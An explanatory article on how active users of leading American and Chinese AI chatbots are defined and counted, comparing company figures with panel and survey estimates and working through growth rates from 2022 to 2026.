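# Active users of leading AI chatbots in the United States and China since 2022

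## What an active user is and how users are counted

An AI chatbot is a program that answers requests written or spoken in ordinary language. The leading American chatbots are ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, Google's Gemini, and Meta AI, which Meta has built into WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook. The leading Chinese chatbots are ByteDance's Doubao, Alibaba's Qwen, and DeepSeek, from the company of the same name. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, and people use the Chinese chatbots mostly there, so the user counts for American and Chinese chatbots cover largely separate populations.

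Companies and measurement firms publish counts of these chatbots' "active users". The phrase has no fixed meaning, and anyone who wants to use such a count needs answers to five questions:

- What period does it cover: a day, a week or a month?
- What does someone have to do to count as active? It may be sending a message, opening an app or just loading a web page.
- Which products does it include? Some counts cover only a standalone app, meaning an app or website whose main purpose is the chatbot. Others add built-in assistants, which people reach from inside another product such as a messaging app.
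- Which countries does it cover?
- Does it tally people, accounts or devices?

Headline figures often answer the first question and none of the others.

### Daily, weekly and monthly counts

Daily, weekly and monthly active users are the numbers of distinct users who used a product at least once in a day, week or month. Whoever does the counting defines what a distinct user is. Suppose a chatbot has four users. Ana opens it every day, Ben every Monday, Chloe only on the 3rd of the month and Dev only on the 20th. The monthly count is four. In a week without the 3rd or the 20th, the weekly count is two (Ana and Ben), and on the Tuesday of that week the daily count is one (Ana).

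Every weekly user is also a monthly user, as Mobile Dev Memo's *The WAU effect* points out, so the monthly count is at least as large as the weekly one. How much larger it is depends on how regularly people come back. That variation makes ChatGPT and Gemini harder to compare, because OpenAI publishes weekly figures and Google publishes monthly ones.

It is unclear why OpenAI chose to report weekly users. Mobile Dev Memo, a trade publication on mobile apps, could name only one other consumer product of comparable size with a weekly figure, Apple's App Store. It suggested that a weekly count hides how many people start and stop using a product, and that a company can time the release of a new model to raise the count for a particular week. It offered no evidence that OpenAI has done this.

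Two weekly counts may not match. The measurement firm Similarweb runs its week from Monday to Sunday and averages over the period the customer selects, according to its *Using App Usage and Engagement*. OpenAI's research series counts users over the seven days before the first of each month.

### Which action counts as use

That research series gives the clearest definition of an active user that any of these companies has published with a count. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) defines a user as active if they sent a message in the seven-day window, so opening the app to read an old conversation would not count. OpenAI excludes users under 18 and countries where ChatGPT does not operate. The data cover the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, and the wider dataset omits business accounts and Codex, the company's coding tool, according to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026).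 The project also excludes people who have opted out of letting the company train on their data, according to an OpenAI methodology document (2026).

OpenAI's headline figures may not follow the same rule. On 4 August 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced that the product was on track for 700 million weekly active users that week, but his statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), did not define an active user. OpenAI repeated the figure in September in *How people are using ChatGPT*, which introduced a study of consumer plans. That study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), estimated that around 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July. It also counted more than 700 million weekly users on consumer plans, according to *What do people actually use ChatGPT for?* (Orland, 2025). The headline and research figures therefore probably follow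 similar rules, but the headline figure would be higher if it included teenagers and office accounts, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell by how much.

The European Union's Digital Services Act sets duties for online platforms partly by their number of "active recipients", and *Between Search and Platform* (2026) examines which ChatGPT users would qualify. The clearest case is people who use custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task. The paper argues that if the law treats ChatGPT as a platform at all, everyone who submits a prompt should count too. It finds no clear rule for how much interaction amounts to "engagement". A user count in a European legal filing could therefore differ from a weekly figure in a press release even if both are correct.

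### Company records, panels and surveys

A company counts its active users from data on its own servers. Each message is linked to an account or, if the person has not logged in, to some trace of the browser or device. The company chooses a time period, removes repeats, applies its exclusions and adds up what remains. It sees far more of the activity than any outsider does, but its total is a number of accounts and devices rather than people. Orland reported that OpenAI acknowledges it may count a logged-out user once for each device and someone with two email addresses twice, both of which inflate the figure.

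People can also trigger built-in assistants by accident, which makes active users harder to count. Partly for this reason, Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) expresses some doubt about Meta's user count for Meta AI.

Outside firms never see those servers. They watch a sample of devices and scale up. Similarweb describes four inputs:

- analytics that millions of websites and apps share with it directly
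- anonymous behaviour data from devices that run its own consumer products
- data from partners, including internet providers
- public information that it collects automatically from websites and apps

It removes personal information, sorts and merges the inputs, and trains statistical models that weight the sample and calibrate the result. This produces an independent estimate of how many users a site or app has.

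That estimate counts something closer to devices than to people. According to Similarweb's *Unique Visitors*, the firm sees one identifier per device and treats it as one user. It adds desktop and mobile web visitors together without removing duplicates, so a person who opens chatgpt.com on a laptop and in a phone's browser counts twice. Visitors count once the page loads, even if they type nothing. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) used an academic browsing panel to measure visits and messages separately. It found that 9,481 households, or 20.9% of the panel, visited ChatGPT's site within ten months, logged in or not, and it tracked messages through the site's network requests. The message data still included some preparatory requests, and the study counted households rather than individuals.

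Jansen, Jung and Salminen compared a year of Similarweb's panel estimates with counts from Google Analytics, a tool that site owners install to count their own visitors, for 86 websites in 26 countries. On average, Similarweb's figures were 38.7% lower for unique visitors and 19.4% lower for total visits. Some of that gap may be error in Google Analytics, which relies on cookies. Similarweb argues that cookie-based tools overcount because people who delete their cookies are counted again as new visitors. The test also dates from 2022, and Similarweb has changed its models since. But Similarweb itself tells customers to expect its trends to line up with their own data, which is a weaker claim than saying the totals will match. This suggests that panels are better suited to measuring growth rates and rankings than absolute numbers.

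Even trends can mislead when a firm revises its method. Similarweb's *Upgrading App Intelligence Data* announced that the company had recalculated 37 months of app history, effective 1 September 2026. The company also added active-user estimates for iPhones in 41 of its 58 markets and for Android phones in 13. A figure copied in 2025 and one from late 2026 therefore belong to different series.

Sensor Tower, a rival measurement firm, draws on a panel that its *Advanced Usage Insights* describes as millions of mobile users. It recruits them through its own apps, whose users provide de-identified data in exchange. These users may not resemble everyone else, so the modelling has to correct for that. The company says its estimates hold up against figures from publicly traded companies. That is a real check, but it is of limited help with a private company that publishes a user count only occasionally.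 Daring Fireball's *What's the Deal With Sensor Tower?* (2023), written during an argument about the social network Threads, said that the firm can estimate these numbers but can't know them. Coverage is also partial, with the web figures in Sensor Tower's *State of Web 2026* spanning 56 markets.

The usual source for China is QuestMobile, but less information is available about how it counts users. QuestMobile's *Company Profile* describes its databases and lists its clients, but gives neither a sample size nor a counting method. The clients include ByteDance and Alibaba, whose chatbots QuestMobile ranks. A rival, iResearch, says it counts devices. Its quarterly report on mobile traffic, *中国移动互联网流量季度报告* (2026), put 1.462 billion devices on China's mobile internet in early 2026, more than the country's population of about 1.4 billion. iResearch's monthly report on AI, *2026年4月中国头部AI用户行为月报*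 (2026), covers more than an app ranking does, combining apps, websites and individuals' direct use of the models through programming interfaces. It publishes the result as an index against the average company, which readers can't convert into a number of users without knowing that average.

Surveys ask people directly, which avoids the problem of counting accounts or devices instead of people. A pollster questions a sample, reweights the answers so that the sample resembles the population, and reports the share who use the technology, called the adoption rate. Multiplying that rate by the population gives an estimate of the number of users. In the late-2025 poll behind Epoch AI's article, about 35% of registered US voters had used ChatGPT in the past week. In a hypothetical population of 200 million, that rate would mean 70 million users, with a margin of error of roughly 6 million either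 way for a random sample of 1,000.

The wording of a survey question can affect the result more than sampling error does. In the same article, 54% of women and 60% of men had used at least one AI tool in the past week, but in a November wave of polling by Epoch's partner, only 38.9% of voters said they used AI tools once or twice a week or more. Some of the difference presumably comes from people who used a tool that week but don't use one every week. Surveys also depend on respondents noticing that they have used AI, and they may not notice when the assistant is built into a search box. A poll of American voters also doesn't cover teenagers or people in India. In China, the official internet statistics body, CNNIC, reports its own adoption rate for generative AI.

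### A worked example: ChatGPT in August 2025

A panel estimate and a company figure for ChatGPT both exist for August 2025, so the two kinds of count can be compared. DataReportal's *Digital 2026*, which uses Similarweb's data, gives 557 million monthly users of ChatGPT's mobile app and 489 million unique visitors to its website. The data do not cover China.

Taken at face value, those two figures give a total that depends on how many people used both the app and the website. ChatGPT had 557 million monthly users if every website visitor also used the app, and 557 + 489 = 1,046 million if nobody used both.

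OpenAI reported 700 million weekly users for the first week of August. Kepios, the firm behind DataReportal, calculated from Similarweb's August data that monthly users were roughly 1.3 times weekly users, which implies about 910 million monthly users. The panel's app and website counts add up to 1,046 million, so they are consistent with that estimate if 136 million people, or 28% of the website's visitors, used both.

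The overlap needed changes quickly with the assumptions:

| Weekly users (millions) | Monthly-to-weekly ratio | Implied monthly users (millions) | Overlap needed to match the panel (millions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 700 | 1.2 | 840 | 206 |
| 700 | 1.3 | 910 | 136 |
| 750 | 1.3 | 975 | 71 |
| 700 | 1.5 | 1,050 | None; the panel is 4 short |
| 700 | 2.0 | 1,400 | None; the panel is 354 short |

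The table includes the third row because ChatGPT was growing during the period. DataReportal notes that weekly users had passed 750 million by September, and bases its own estimate of around 1 billion monthly users on these later weekly figures.

The last row reflects Mobile Dev Memo's suggestion that ChatGPT's monthly count might be at least double its weekly one. This is an inference from a belief that ChatGPT retains users poorly, not a measurement. The 1.3 ratio is also uncertain because it comes from one panel in one month, and August falls in the northern school holidays, when chatbot use drops. If Kepios calculated the ratio from device-level data, it may also be too high, because a person who uses the app one week and the website the next would be counted as one user in each week but two in the month.

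The two sources are therefore compatible, but neither confirms the other. An overlap of 28% looks low for a product that many people use on both a phone and a computer. It is more likely that the overlap was larger and Similarweb's figures were too low. The average shortfall that Jansen and colleagues found supports this explanation, as does the lack of iPhone estimates for many markets before September 2026. Duplicate accounts in OpenAI's count would also help explain the difference.

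### Doubling time

Once two counts share a definition, their growth can be expressed as a doubling time: how long the count would take to double if it kept growing at its current percentage rate. If a product had N1 users at one date and N2 users a time t later, then

doubling time = ln 2 × t / ln(N2/N1)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take an invented chatbot that goes from 200 million weekly users to 300 million in six months. The doubling time is 0.693 × 6 / 0.405, or about 10.3 months.

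If the company switches to monthly reporting between the two figures, and its monthly count is 1.3 times its weekly one, the second figure becomes 390 million and the formula gives 6.2 months. The chatbot appears to be growing much faster, though it has the same users as in the weekly example.

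## ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI: company figures against independent estimates

OpenAI releases ChatGPT's weekly count at irregular intervals, usually at a product event or in a company announcement, and as a round number.

| Date | Weekly users of ChatGPT | Remarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2023 | 100 million | |
| August 2024 | More than 200 million | |
| December 2024 | 300 million | |
| February 2025 | More than 400 million | |
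| End of March 2025 | 500 million | OpenAI restated this figure in August 2025 |
| August 2025 | 700 million | "On track" for that week |
| October 2025 | 800 million | "More than 800 million" in November |
| February 2026 | More than 900 million | |
| August 2026 | More than 1 billion | |
| Late September 2026 | More than 1.2 billion | Same figure in November and early December |

Most of the dates are easy to confirm. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI says ChatGPT usage has doubled since last year*, quoted a report that ChatGPT had more than 200 million weekly users, twice as many as the previous November. Fortune (2025) gave the figures for December 2024 and February 2025. The 500 million figure comes from Nick Turley's August 2025 statement, which Willison reproduced. TNW's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) dates the 800 million figure to October 2025, when Sam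 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave it. An OpenAI post about business customers repeated it in November. 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT user base surges 350% in 18 months* quotes OpenAI on the 900 million figure.

The billion-user mark is harder to date because OpenAI announced it several times in different words. On 31 July 2026 the company said its models had reached more than one billion active users. According to CTV News, that total covered ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and ChatGPT Work, which connects to other applications. OpenAI gave no time period in the statement, which TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses* (2026) also quotes. On 6 August OpenAI claimed a billion weekly users for ChatGPT itself, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026), and OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026)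 repeated the claim on 31 August. The July figure therefore doesn't belong in a weekly series, where the billion should be dated to August.

ChatGPT's user count doubled in about 8 months between February and October 2025. Over the next ten months it rose by only a quarter, from 800 million to 1 billion, which gives a doubling time of 0.693 × 10 / 0.223, or about 31 months. Because these counts are rounded, the doubling time could be 37 months if the true count in October 2025 was 830 million, or 26 months if the true count in August 2026 was 1.04 billion. Growth slowed sharply in all three cases.

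Independent estimates agree fairly well with OpenAI's growth figures. Varghese (2026) reported Sensor Tower's estimate that monthly users of the ChatGPT app grew 62% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Interpolating between OpenAI's announcements gives growth of about 68% in weekly users from May 2025 to May 2026. Web data also suggest a slowdown in late 2025. Muppidi's *ChatGPT Nears 900 Million Weekly Active Users But Gemini is Catching Up* cites Sensor Tower data in which visits to ChatGPT's website rose about 1% between August and November.

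Because of the slowdown, OpenAI missed a target. The Information reported that the company had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and was only approaching that number about seven months later. The target looked reasonable in October 2025, since the count would have passed a billion by the end of December if it had kept doubling every 8 months.

### The jump in late 2026

ChatGPT took ten months to grow from 800 million to 1 billion weekly users, then added another 200 million in two months or less. OpenAI announced the new figure of more than 1.2 billion at its developer conference on 29 September, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026).

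On 2 November Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's consumer products, said that growth was accelerating. IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) reports him saying that ChatGPT had gone from 1 billion to 1.2 billion weekly users in the past 60 days, or about 100 million more every 30 days, which gives a doubling time of 7.6 months. But sixty days before the interview was 3 September, and OpenAI had already announced 1.2 billion on 29 September. Either Fry was loosely describing August and September, or all of the growth came in the first half of the 60 days. At 100 million a month, ChatGPT would have had about 1.4 billion weekly users by early December, but DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI was still saying "over 1.2 billion" then. The count may have stalled, or OpenAI may be waiting to announce the next round number.

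Counting users of more products could explain a jump like this, and OpenAI's wording allows for that. *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) attributed the billion weekly users to "our products", and OpenAI described the September figure as "our collective 1.2B weekly users", according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. However, ChatGPT Work and Codex together had only a little over 35 million weekly users in September. Even if none of them used ordinary ChatGPT and OpenAI had just started including them, they would account for less than a fifth of the increase. These numbers also weaken the explanation in IT之家's September report, which linked the growth to AI's spread into the workplace.

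A change in how OpenAI counts logged-out users would matter more. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) notes that OpenAI has not made clear when it began including them in its public figures, but found no proof of deliberate manipulation. The change probably came too early to explain the jump, because OpenAI's 2025 study already included logged-out users and its total matched the headline figure of the time.

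The remaining explanations for the increase are that the summer dip in use ended when students went back to school in September, and that OpenAI had just released a new model, GPT-6 Astra. Fry also said that 250 million people a week use ChatGPT's voice features and that users generate 1.5 billion images a week, but without earlier figures it is unclear whether voice or images brought in new users.

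The number of paying users offers a partial check, because few people pay for duplicate accounts. OpenAI reported more than 50 million consumer subscribers and 9 million paying business users in February 2026, and more than 100 million paying users in December. Paying users grew faster than the headline count, which suggests that much of the growth is real, though this is weak evidence about September in particular.

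### How a wrong figure enters a series

OpenAI didn't publish the figure of 800 million ChatGPT users that many lists give for April 2025. Fortune reported that Altman, in an interview with TED that month, said that "something like 10% of the world uses our systems a lot" and suggested that the user base had doubled in a few weeks. Google (2025), arguing in an antitrust case that it faced strong competition, then cited the remark as "putting the number of users at approximately 800 million", which is 10% of a world population of about 8 billion.

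Altman's mid-April figure of about 800 million doesn't fit OpenAI's own series, which has 500 million weekly users at the end of March and 700 million in early August. ChatGPT would have had to gain 300 million users in about two weeks and then lose 100 million by August. Steady growth between the two company figures would give about 515 million in mid-April. Altman may have meant monthly users, or people who reach OpenAI's models through other companies' products, but he didn't specify either.

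One bad data point like this can greatly distort a growth rate. If 800 million is used for April, ChatGPT's weekly count appears to double in two months and then stay flat until October, when OpenAI actually announced that figure.

Mixing up weekly and monthly counts causes a similar problem. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) compared Gemini's 750 million monthly users with an estimated 810 million for ChatGPT, a gap of 60 million. But OpenAI had reported more than 800 million *weekly* users the previous autumn, and Muppidi's article put the weekly count at nearly 900 million in December. ChatGPT's monthly count must have been higher, so its lead was probably several hundred million.

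### Gemini's monthly count

Google reports monthly users for the Gemini app, mostly alongside its quarterly results.

| Date | Monthly users of the Gemini app | Origin of the figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | 90 million | Court documents |
| March 2025 | 350 million | Court documents |
| May 2025 | 400 million | Google's I/O conference |
| July 2025 | 450 million | Google |
| October 2025 | More than 650 million | Quarterly results |
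| February 2026 | More than 750 million | Quarterly results |
| May 2026 | More than 900 million | Google's I/O conference |
| July 2026 | 950 million | Quarterly results |
| August 2026 | More than 1 billion | Google's blog |

The two court figures come from Li (2025), *Gemini app hits 650+ million monthly users as Google/YouTube reports 300M subscribers*. Neowin's *These 13 Google products now have more than 1 billion users each* (2026) gives both conference figures, and TechCrunch's *Google's AI Overviews have 2B monthly users* gives the July 2025 figure. The 650 million figure comes from Pichai (2025), the chief executive's remarks to investors. EconoTimes' *Google Says Its Gemini App Passed One Billion Monthly Users* (2026) dates the 950 million figure to 22 July 2026.

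Google announced on 11 August 2026 that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, in *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026). Some accounts give the date as October because Sundar Pichai mentioned the figure when he presented Alphabet's results that month. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) reported his remark.

Gemini's user count nearly quadrupled in the five months to March 2025, a doubling time of about two and a half months. From October 2025 to August 2026 the doubling time was about 16 months, roughly half of ChatGPT's over the same period. This compares a monthly series with a weekly one, which is reasonable as long as neither product's ratio of monthly to weekly users changed much. According to Li, Pichai had aimed for 500 million users by the end of 2025, and Gemini had more than 650 million by October.

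#### Why Sensor Tower counts fewer Gemini users

Google put Gemini's active users at 900 million in May 2026. Sensor Tower's estimate for the same month, as reported by The News in Data, was 662 million, or 26% lower.

AI features in Google's other products, such as its search engine, probably don't explain the gap. Li thought that the October 2025 figure of 650 million covered only the standalone Gemini app on Android, iPhones and the web, and Google publishes separate counts for the AI features in its search engine. But SiliconANGLE noted that Google has not explained what someone must do to count as an active user.

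Sensor Tower may undercount all chatbots. ChatGPT's figures allow a rough test. Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT had about 1.1 billion monthly users in May. Interpolating between OpenAI's announcements gives about 950 million weekly users that month, or about 1.24 billion monthly users at Kepios's ratio of 1.3 monthly users to each weekly user. Sensor Tower's estimate would then be 11% too low. Raising its Gemini estimate to match gives about 740 million, which closes a third of the gap. The result is sensitive to the ratio, though. With a ratio of 1.5, the same correction gives about 860 million for Gemini and closes most of the gap.

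The other likely explanation for the gap is that Google has been replacing its older voice assistant, Google Assistant, with Gemini on Android phones. Google may count someone who asks such a phone to set a timer as a Gemini user, even if they never open the app, and an outside panel could miss that use. Preinstallation alone wouldn't explain the gap, because a panel can still detect people opening a preinstalled app.

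Google's data are consistent with this account but don't prove it. In August 2026 the company reported that more than 100 million of Gemini's active users were on iOS, the iPhone's operating system. That may leave as many as 900 million who use it only on Android or the web. Comparing Google's iOS figure with Sensor Tower's would be a better test, because if the two were close, the missing users would have to be on Android or the web.

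I think both explanations are probably partly right, but the company figures and independent estimates agree much more closely on growth rates than on user numbers. Muppidi reported Sensor Tower's estimate that Gemini's monthly users rose by roughly 30% between August and November 2025. Interpolating between Google's figures gives 32%.

### Meta AI as a built-in assistant

Meta reported 1 billion monthly users for Meta AI in May 2025, when Gemini had 400 million. Meta AI was the first of the three leading American chatbots to reach a billion by its company's own count. It is also the hardest of the three to compare with other chatbots, because people mostly use it as a built-in assistant.

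In August 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that Meta AI had more than 400 million monthly users and 185 million weekly users, according to techyes. The monthly count was about 2.2 times the weekly one, so most monthly users didn't use Meta AI in a given week. ChatGPT's ratio a year later was an estimated 1.3. If Meta AI's ratio was the same in May 2025, its billion monthly users meant about 460 million weekly users, fewer than the 500 million ChatGPT had in March.

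Epoch AI doubted Meta's count of Meta AI users partly because of accidental use. Someone who deliberately asks Meta AI one question a month in WhatsApp still belongs in a monthly count. Both accidental use and deliberate but infrequent use would produce a high ratio of monthly to weekly users, so the ratio can't distinguish between them.

Analysts who compare chatbot apps have a more practical reason to leave out Meta AI. Panel data on which apps people open can show that someone opened WhatsApp, but can't easily show whether they wrote to a friend or to Meta AI. As a result, there is no independent estimate to compare with Meta's figure, as there is with Google's from Sensor Tower.

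Meta AI's figure of 1 billion monthly users is also old, dating from May 2025. The assistant had 400 million monthly users in August 2024 and 700 million in the fourth quarter of that year. In August 2024 it had not yet launched in Britain, Brazil or the European Union, so some of the growth may reflect new countries. As of October 2026 Meta had not given a newer total, according to The News in Data. A chart that places Meta AI's billion next to Gemini's compares figures 15 months apart.

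### Claude and Grok

Anthropic doesn't publish a user count for its chatbot, Claude, and two estimates credited to Sensor Tower for the second quarter of 2026 differ widely. Varghese gave 56 million monthly users, which covers only the mobile app. The News in Data gave 245 million for May, which is probably Sensor Tower's "True Audience", a measure that combines mobile apps and the web and counts each user once. Sensor Tower (2026) described Claude's growth on that measure as "led by a strong web presence". If the 245 million is the True Audience figure, about three quarters of Claude's users didn't use the app. Similarweb's estimate for the app alone rose from 9 million in August 2025 to 157 million in August 2026. The two firms agree that Claude grew very fast, but they probably disagree about how many people use the app.

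Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had 117 million monthly users in March 2026, according to SpaceX's stock-market filing. The News in Data notes that the filing doesn't explain how it counts people who use Grok inside the social network X.

### Use inside the United States

The company totals above are worldwide. For the United States, OpenAI has given a number of prompts rather than users. In July 2025, Americans sent about 330 million of ChatGPT's roughly 2.5 billion daily prompts, or 13%. If they sent as many prompts per user as everyone else, they made up about 92 million of the 700 million weekly users. The survey behind Epoch AI's article gives a similar estimate of 93 million if its figure of 35% for registered voters is applied to all of the roughly 265 million American adults. The match is partly luck, because the survey came several months later and adults who aren't registered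 to vote may use ChatGPT less.

Computers also account for a slightly larger share of AI use in the United States than worldwide. Graphite estimates that mobile apps account for 75% of American use and 83% of use worldwide, so a ranking based only on apps leaves out about a quarter of American use.

The best-known estimate of ChatGPT's declining share comes from the app-data firm Apptopia. It estimated that ChatGPT's share of daily users of chatbot mobile apps in the United States fell from about 69% in January 2025 to about 45% in January 2026. The estimate leaves out websites, assistants built into other products, and the rest of the world, where most of ChatGPT's users are.

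Sensor Tower's True Audience measure, which includes web use, shows a similar trend. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) reported that ChatGPT's share of True Audience fell below 50% for the first time in March 2026, while Claude's share in the United States rose from 4.4% to nearly 14% in the year to May. Many Americans uninstalled ChatGPT that March, after OpenAI signed an agreement with the Department of War.

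ChatGPT's share can fall without a drop in its number of users, and most people who try a rival seem to keep using ChatGPT. Sensor Tower found that American ChatGPT users who installed Claude in early 2026 spent only 5% less time on ChatGPT a month later.

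## Doubao, DeepSeek and Qwen: growth in China and how it is measured

The companies behind ChatGPT and Gemini supply the main series of user numbers for those chatbots, and outside estimates serve as a check. ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek seldom publish totals, so most long series for Chinese apps come from QuestMobile, which estimates monthly users of all the leading apps and ranks them together. This makes the Chinese apps easier to compare with each other, but an error in QuestMobile's method could affect all their figures at once.

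### Doubao's growth since 2023

ByteDance began testing Doubao internally in June 2023 and released it two months later, according to KrASIA's *Doubao hits 100 million DAUs as ByteDance extends its AI lead*. *TikTok-owner ByteDance takes the lead in the race* (Zhang, 2024) reported ByteDance's figure of 26 million monthly users in May 2024 and a Sensor Tower estimate of just over 4 million. The two figures are compatible because Sensor Tower covered only iPhones, while ByteDance counted all phones and computers.

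DeepSeek overtook Doubao in early 2025, after the release of its R1 model in January made the company famous. According to QuestMobile figures reported in Chow's *ByteDance chatbot Doubao still China’s most popular AI app*, Doubao had 157 million monthly users in August 2025, up 6.6% from July, and DeepSeek had 143 million, down 4%. These changes imply that Doubao had about 147 million users in July and DeepSeek about 149 million, so Doubao probably regained first place in August, despite the "still" in Chow's headline. QuestMobile also found that almost 40% of the people who left DeepSeek's chatbot in May had switched to Doubao.

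The table gives QuestMobile's monthly users in millions. An asterisk marks a figure calculated from a published growth rate or increase.

| Month | Doubao | DeepSeek | Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2025 | 140* | | |
| July 2025 | 147* | 149* | |
| August 2025 | 157 | 143 | |
| September 2025 | 172 | | |
| May 2026 | 368* | | |
| June 2026 | 382 | 130 | 167 |
| September 2026 | 419 | 123 | 158 |

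The September 2025 figure comes from Parameter, and the June 2026 ranking comes from 凤凰网's *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (2026). The table omits the Asia Society's figure of about 163 million for Doubao, published shortly before the Lunar New Year of 2026. That figure is lower than QuestMobile's count for September 2025, so it probably comes from an earlier month or another firm.

Doubao's 419 million users can be compared with the 382 million reported for June because both figures count monthly users of the standalone app. *QuestMobile发布Q3中国AI应用市场发展报告* (杨, 2026), a summary of QuestMobile's third-quarter report, lists the 419 million on that basis, next to the figures for Qwen and DeepSeek. IT之家 described the same number as Doubao's "de-duplicated total users", which could have meant a wider count, since the company totals in the QuestMobile report it drew on combine apps with mini-programs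 (small programs that run inside apps such as WeChat).

The 382 million figure is very likely for June, though sources differ on the month. TechNode (2026) gave it alongside a total of 499 million for all standalone apps, which it dated to May. *QuestMobile2026 中国移动互联网半年报告* (杨, 2026) dates the same total to June. TechNode also reported that Doubao gained 13.78 million users between May and June, so QuestMobile already had June data.

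QuestMobile put Doubao's growth over the year to June 2026 at 172%, which gives a doubling time of about 8 months. From June to September the count rose 9.7%, for a doubling time of about 22 months. (If the 382 million did belong to May, it would be 30 months.)

The summer holidays don't explain the slowdown, since Doubao's doubling time was about 10 months over the same three months of 2025. Doubao gained about 37 million users in the summer of 2026, compared with 32 million in the summer of 2025, but it started from a base nearly three times as large. Growth was fastest between the two summers, when the number of users more than doubled in the eight months from September 2025 to May 2026. That period includes the Lunar New Year campaigns.

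### Qwen, Yuanbao and Ernie

Alibaba relaunched its Qwen app in November 2025, and it drew more than 30 million monthly users within 23 days, according to KrASIA. Because less than a month had passed, that count includes everyone who had opened the app since the relaunch, even those who tried it once and never came back, so it doesn't show how many people kept using it. By early 2026 Qwen reportedly had more than 100 million monthly users. It reached 167 million in June, then lost 9 million (5.4%) by September. DeepSeek's count fell by the same percentage.

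Tencent released its chatbot, Yuanbao, in May 2024 and advertised it heavily. KrASIA cites an estimate that Tencent had spent nearly 6 billion yuan ($840 million) on advertising it by July 2025. In February 2026 Tencent said Yuanbao had 114 million monthly users, according to iTiger's *AI Giants Battle for Supremacy During Spring Festival*. QuestMobile ranked DeepSeek third among standalone apps in June with 130 million, so Yuanbao must have had fewer.

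Baidu's Ernie launched in March 2023, five months before Doubao, and had the fastest early growth of any Chinese chatbot. Doubao had passed it by April 2024, with almost 9 million iPhone downloads over the previous year compared with Ernie's 8 million. Baidu has since put much of its effort into an assistant inside its main search app, and rankings of standalone apps leave that assistant out.

### QuestMobile's categories

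QuestMobile sorts AI products by where people use them. Its totals for 2026, in millions of monthly users, were:

| Category | June | September | Change over the year to September |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standalone apps | 499 | 546 | +82.1% |
| Assistants inside other apps | 644 | 639 | −15.6% |
| Phone makers' assistants | 755 | 783 | +16.9% |
| Websites on PCs | 172 | | −10.4% |
| Desktop programs | 18 | 26 | +82.3% |

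These totals overlap. Someone who asks Doubao a question, reads an AI answer in the Baidu app and uses the assistant on an OPPO phone is counted in three rows. The June column adds up to about 2.09 billion, but QuestMobile counted only 1.282 billion people on China's entire mobile internet that month.

Even user counts for different standalone apps can't be added together. In September, the counts for Doubao, Qwen and DeepSeek summed to 700 million, but the whole category had 546 million users. At least 154 million of the 700 million must be repeat counts of people who use two or three of the apps.

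QuestMobile's third-quarter report gives a larger total of 1.157 billion users for "general assistants" across all categories, which would be about 90% of everyone on China's mobile internet. But QuestMobile calls this a combined total and assigns 48.9% of it to phone makers and 42.7% to standalone apps. These shares appear to be parts of a sum, so the total probably counts many people twice.

The phone makers' total is also weak evidence that people are choosing to use a chatbot. It includes apps that offer suggestions without being asked, such as OPPO's 小布建议, which had 115 million monthly users in September. QuestMobile calls this "unconscious triggering" and considers it more promising than persuading people to call up an assistant themselves.

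The leading company varies by category. ByteDance is well ahead in standalone apps. Tencent leads in office assistants. Its WorkBuddy had 32 million monthly users in September, compared with about 10 million for Baidu's product and 8 million for Alibaba's. The companies' own figures for November also put Tencent first, with more than 10 million daily users for WorkBuddy and more than 8 million for ByteDance's Doubao Work (Yicai Global, *Tencent, ByteDance Tout AI Office App Gains as User Numbers Surge*, 2026). According to Parameter, the assistants inside Baidu and Douyin, ByteDance's video app, had far larger audiences than the standalone chatbots in 2025.

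The growth rates suggest that standalone apps are catching up with assistants inside other apps. Calculating backwards from those rates, standalone apps had about 300 million users in September 2025, and assistants inside other apps had 757 million. The gap shrank from more than 450 million to 93 million a year later.

However, the 757 million for this one category is more than the 729 million monthly users that QuestMobile reported in 2025 for all AI apps in September, according to Parameter. One category shouldn't be larger than the total. QuestMobile may have since revised its definitions or recalculated its history, as Similarweb did in 2026.

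### The Lunar New Year campaigns of 2026

Chinese technology companies give away money at Lunar New Year to attract users, and in February 2026 they did so to promote their chatbots. Alibaba spent 3 billion yuan (about $437 million), mostly on vouchers for bubble tea and other goods ordered through Qwen. Tencent gave away 1 billion yuan through Yuanbao, and Baidu planned to give away 500 million, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba to Spend USD420 Million Over Chinese New Year*.

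ByteDance's spending is harder to estimate. The company became the AI partner of the state broadcaster's New Year gala, one of the country's most-watched programmes, and offered 100,000 prizes, including robots and electric cars. The Information reported that it also gave away cash gifts of up to 8,888 yuan. Wallstreetcn's *Spring Festival AI Battle Review* (2026) cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that four platforms spent more than 8 billion yuan in total. If those were the same four companies, subtracting the other three's announced budgets leaves about 3.5 billion yuan, which includes ByteDance's spending and anything the other three spent over budget.

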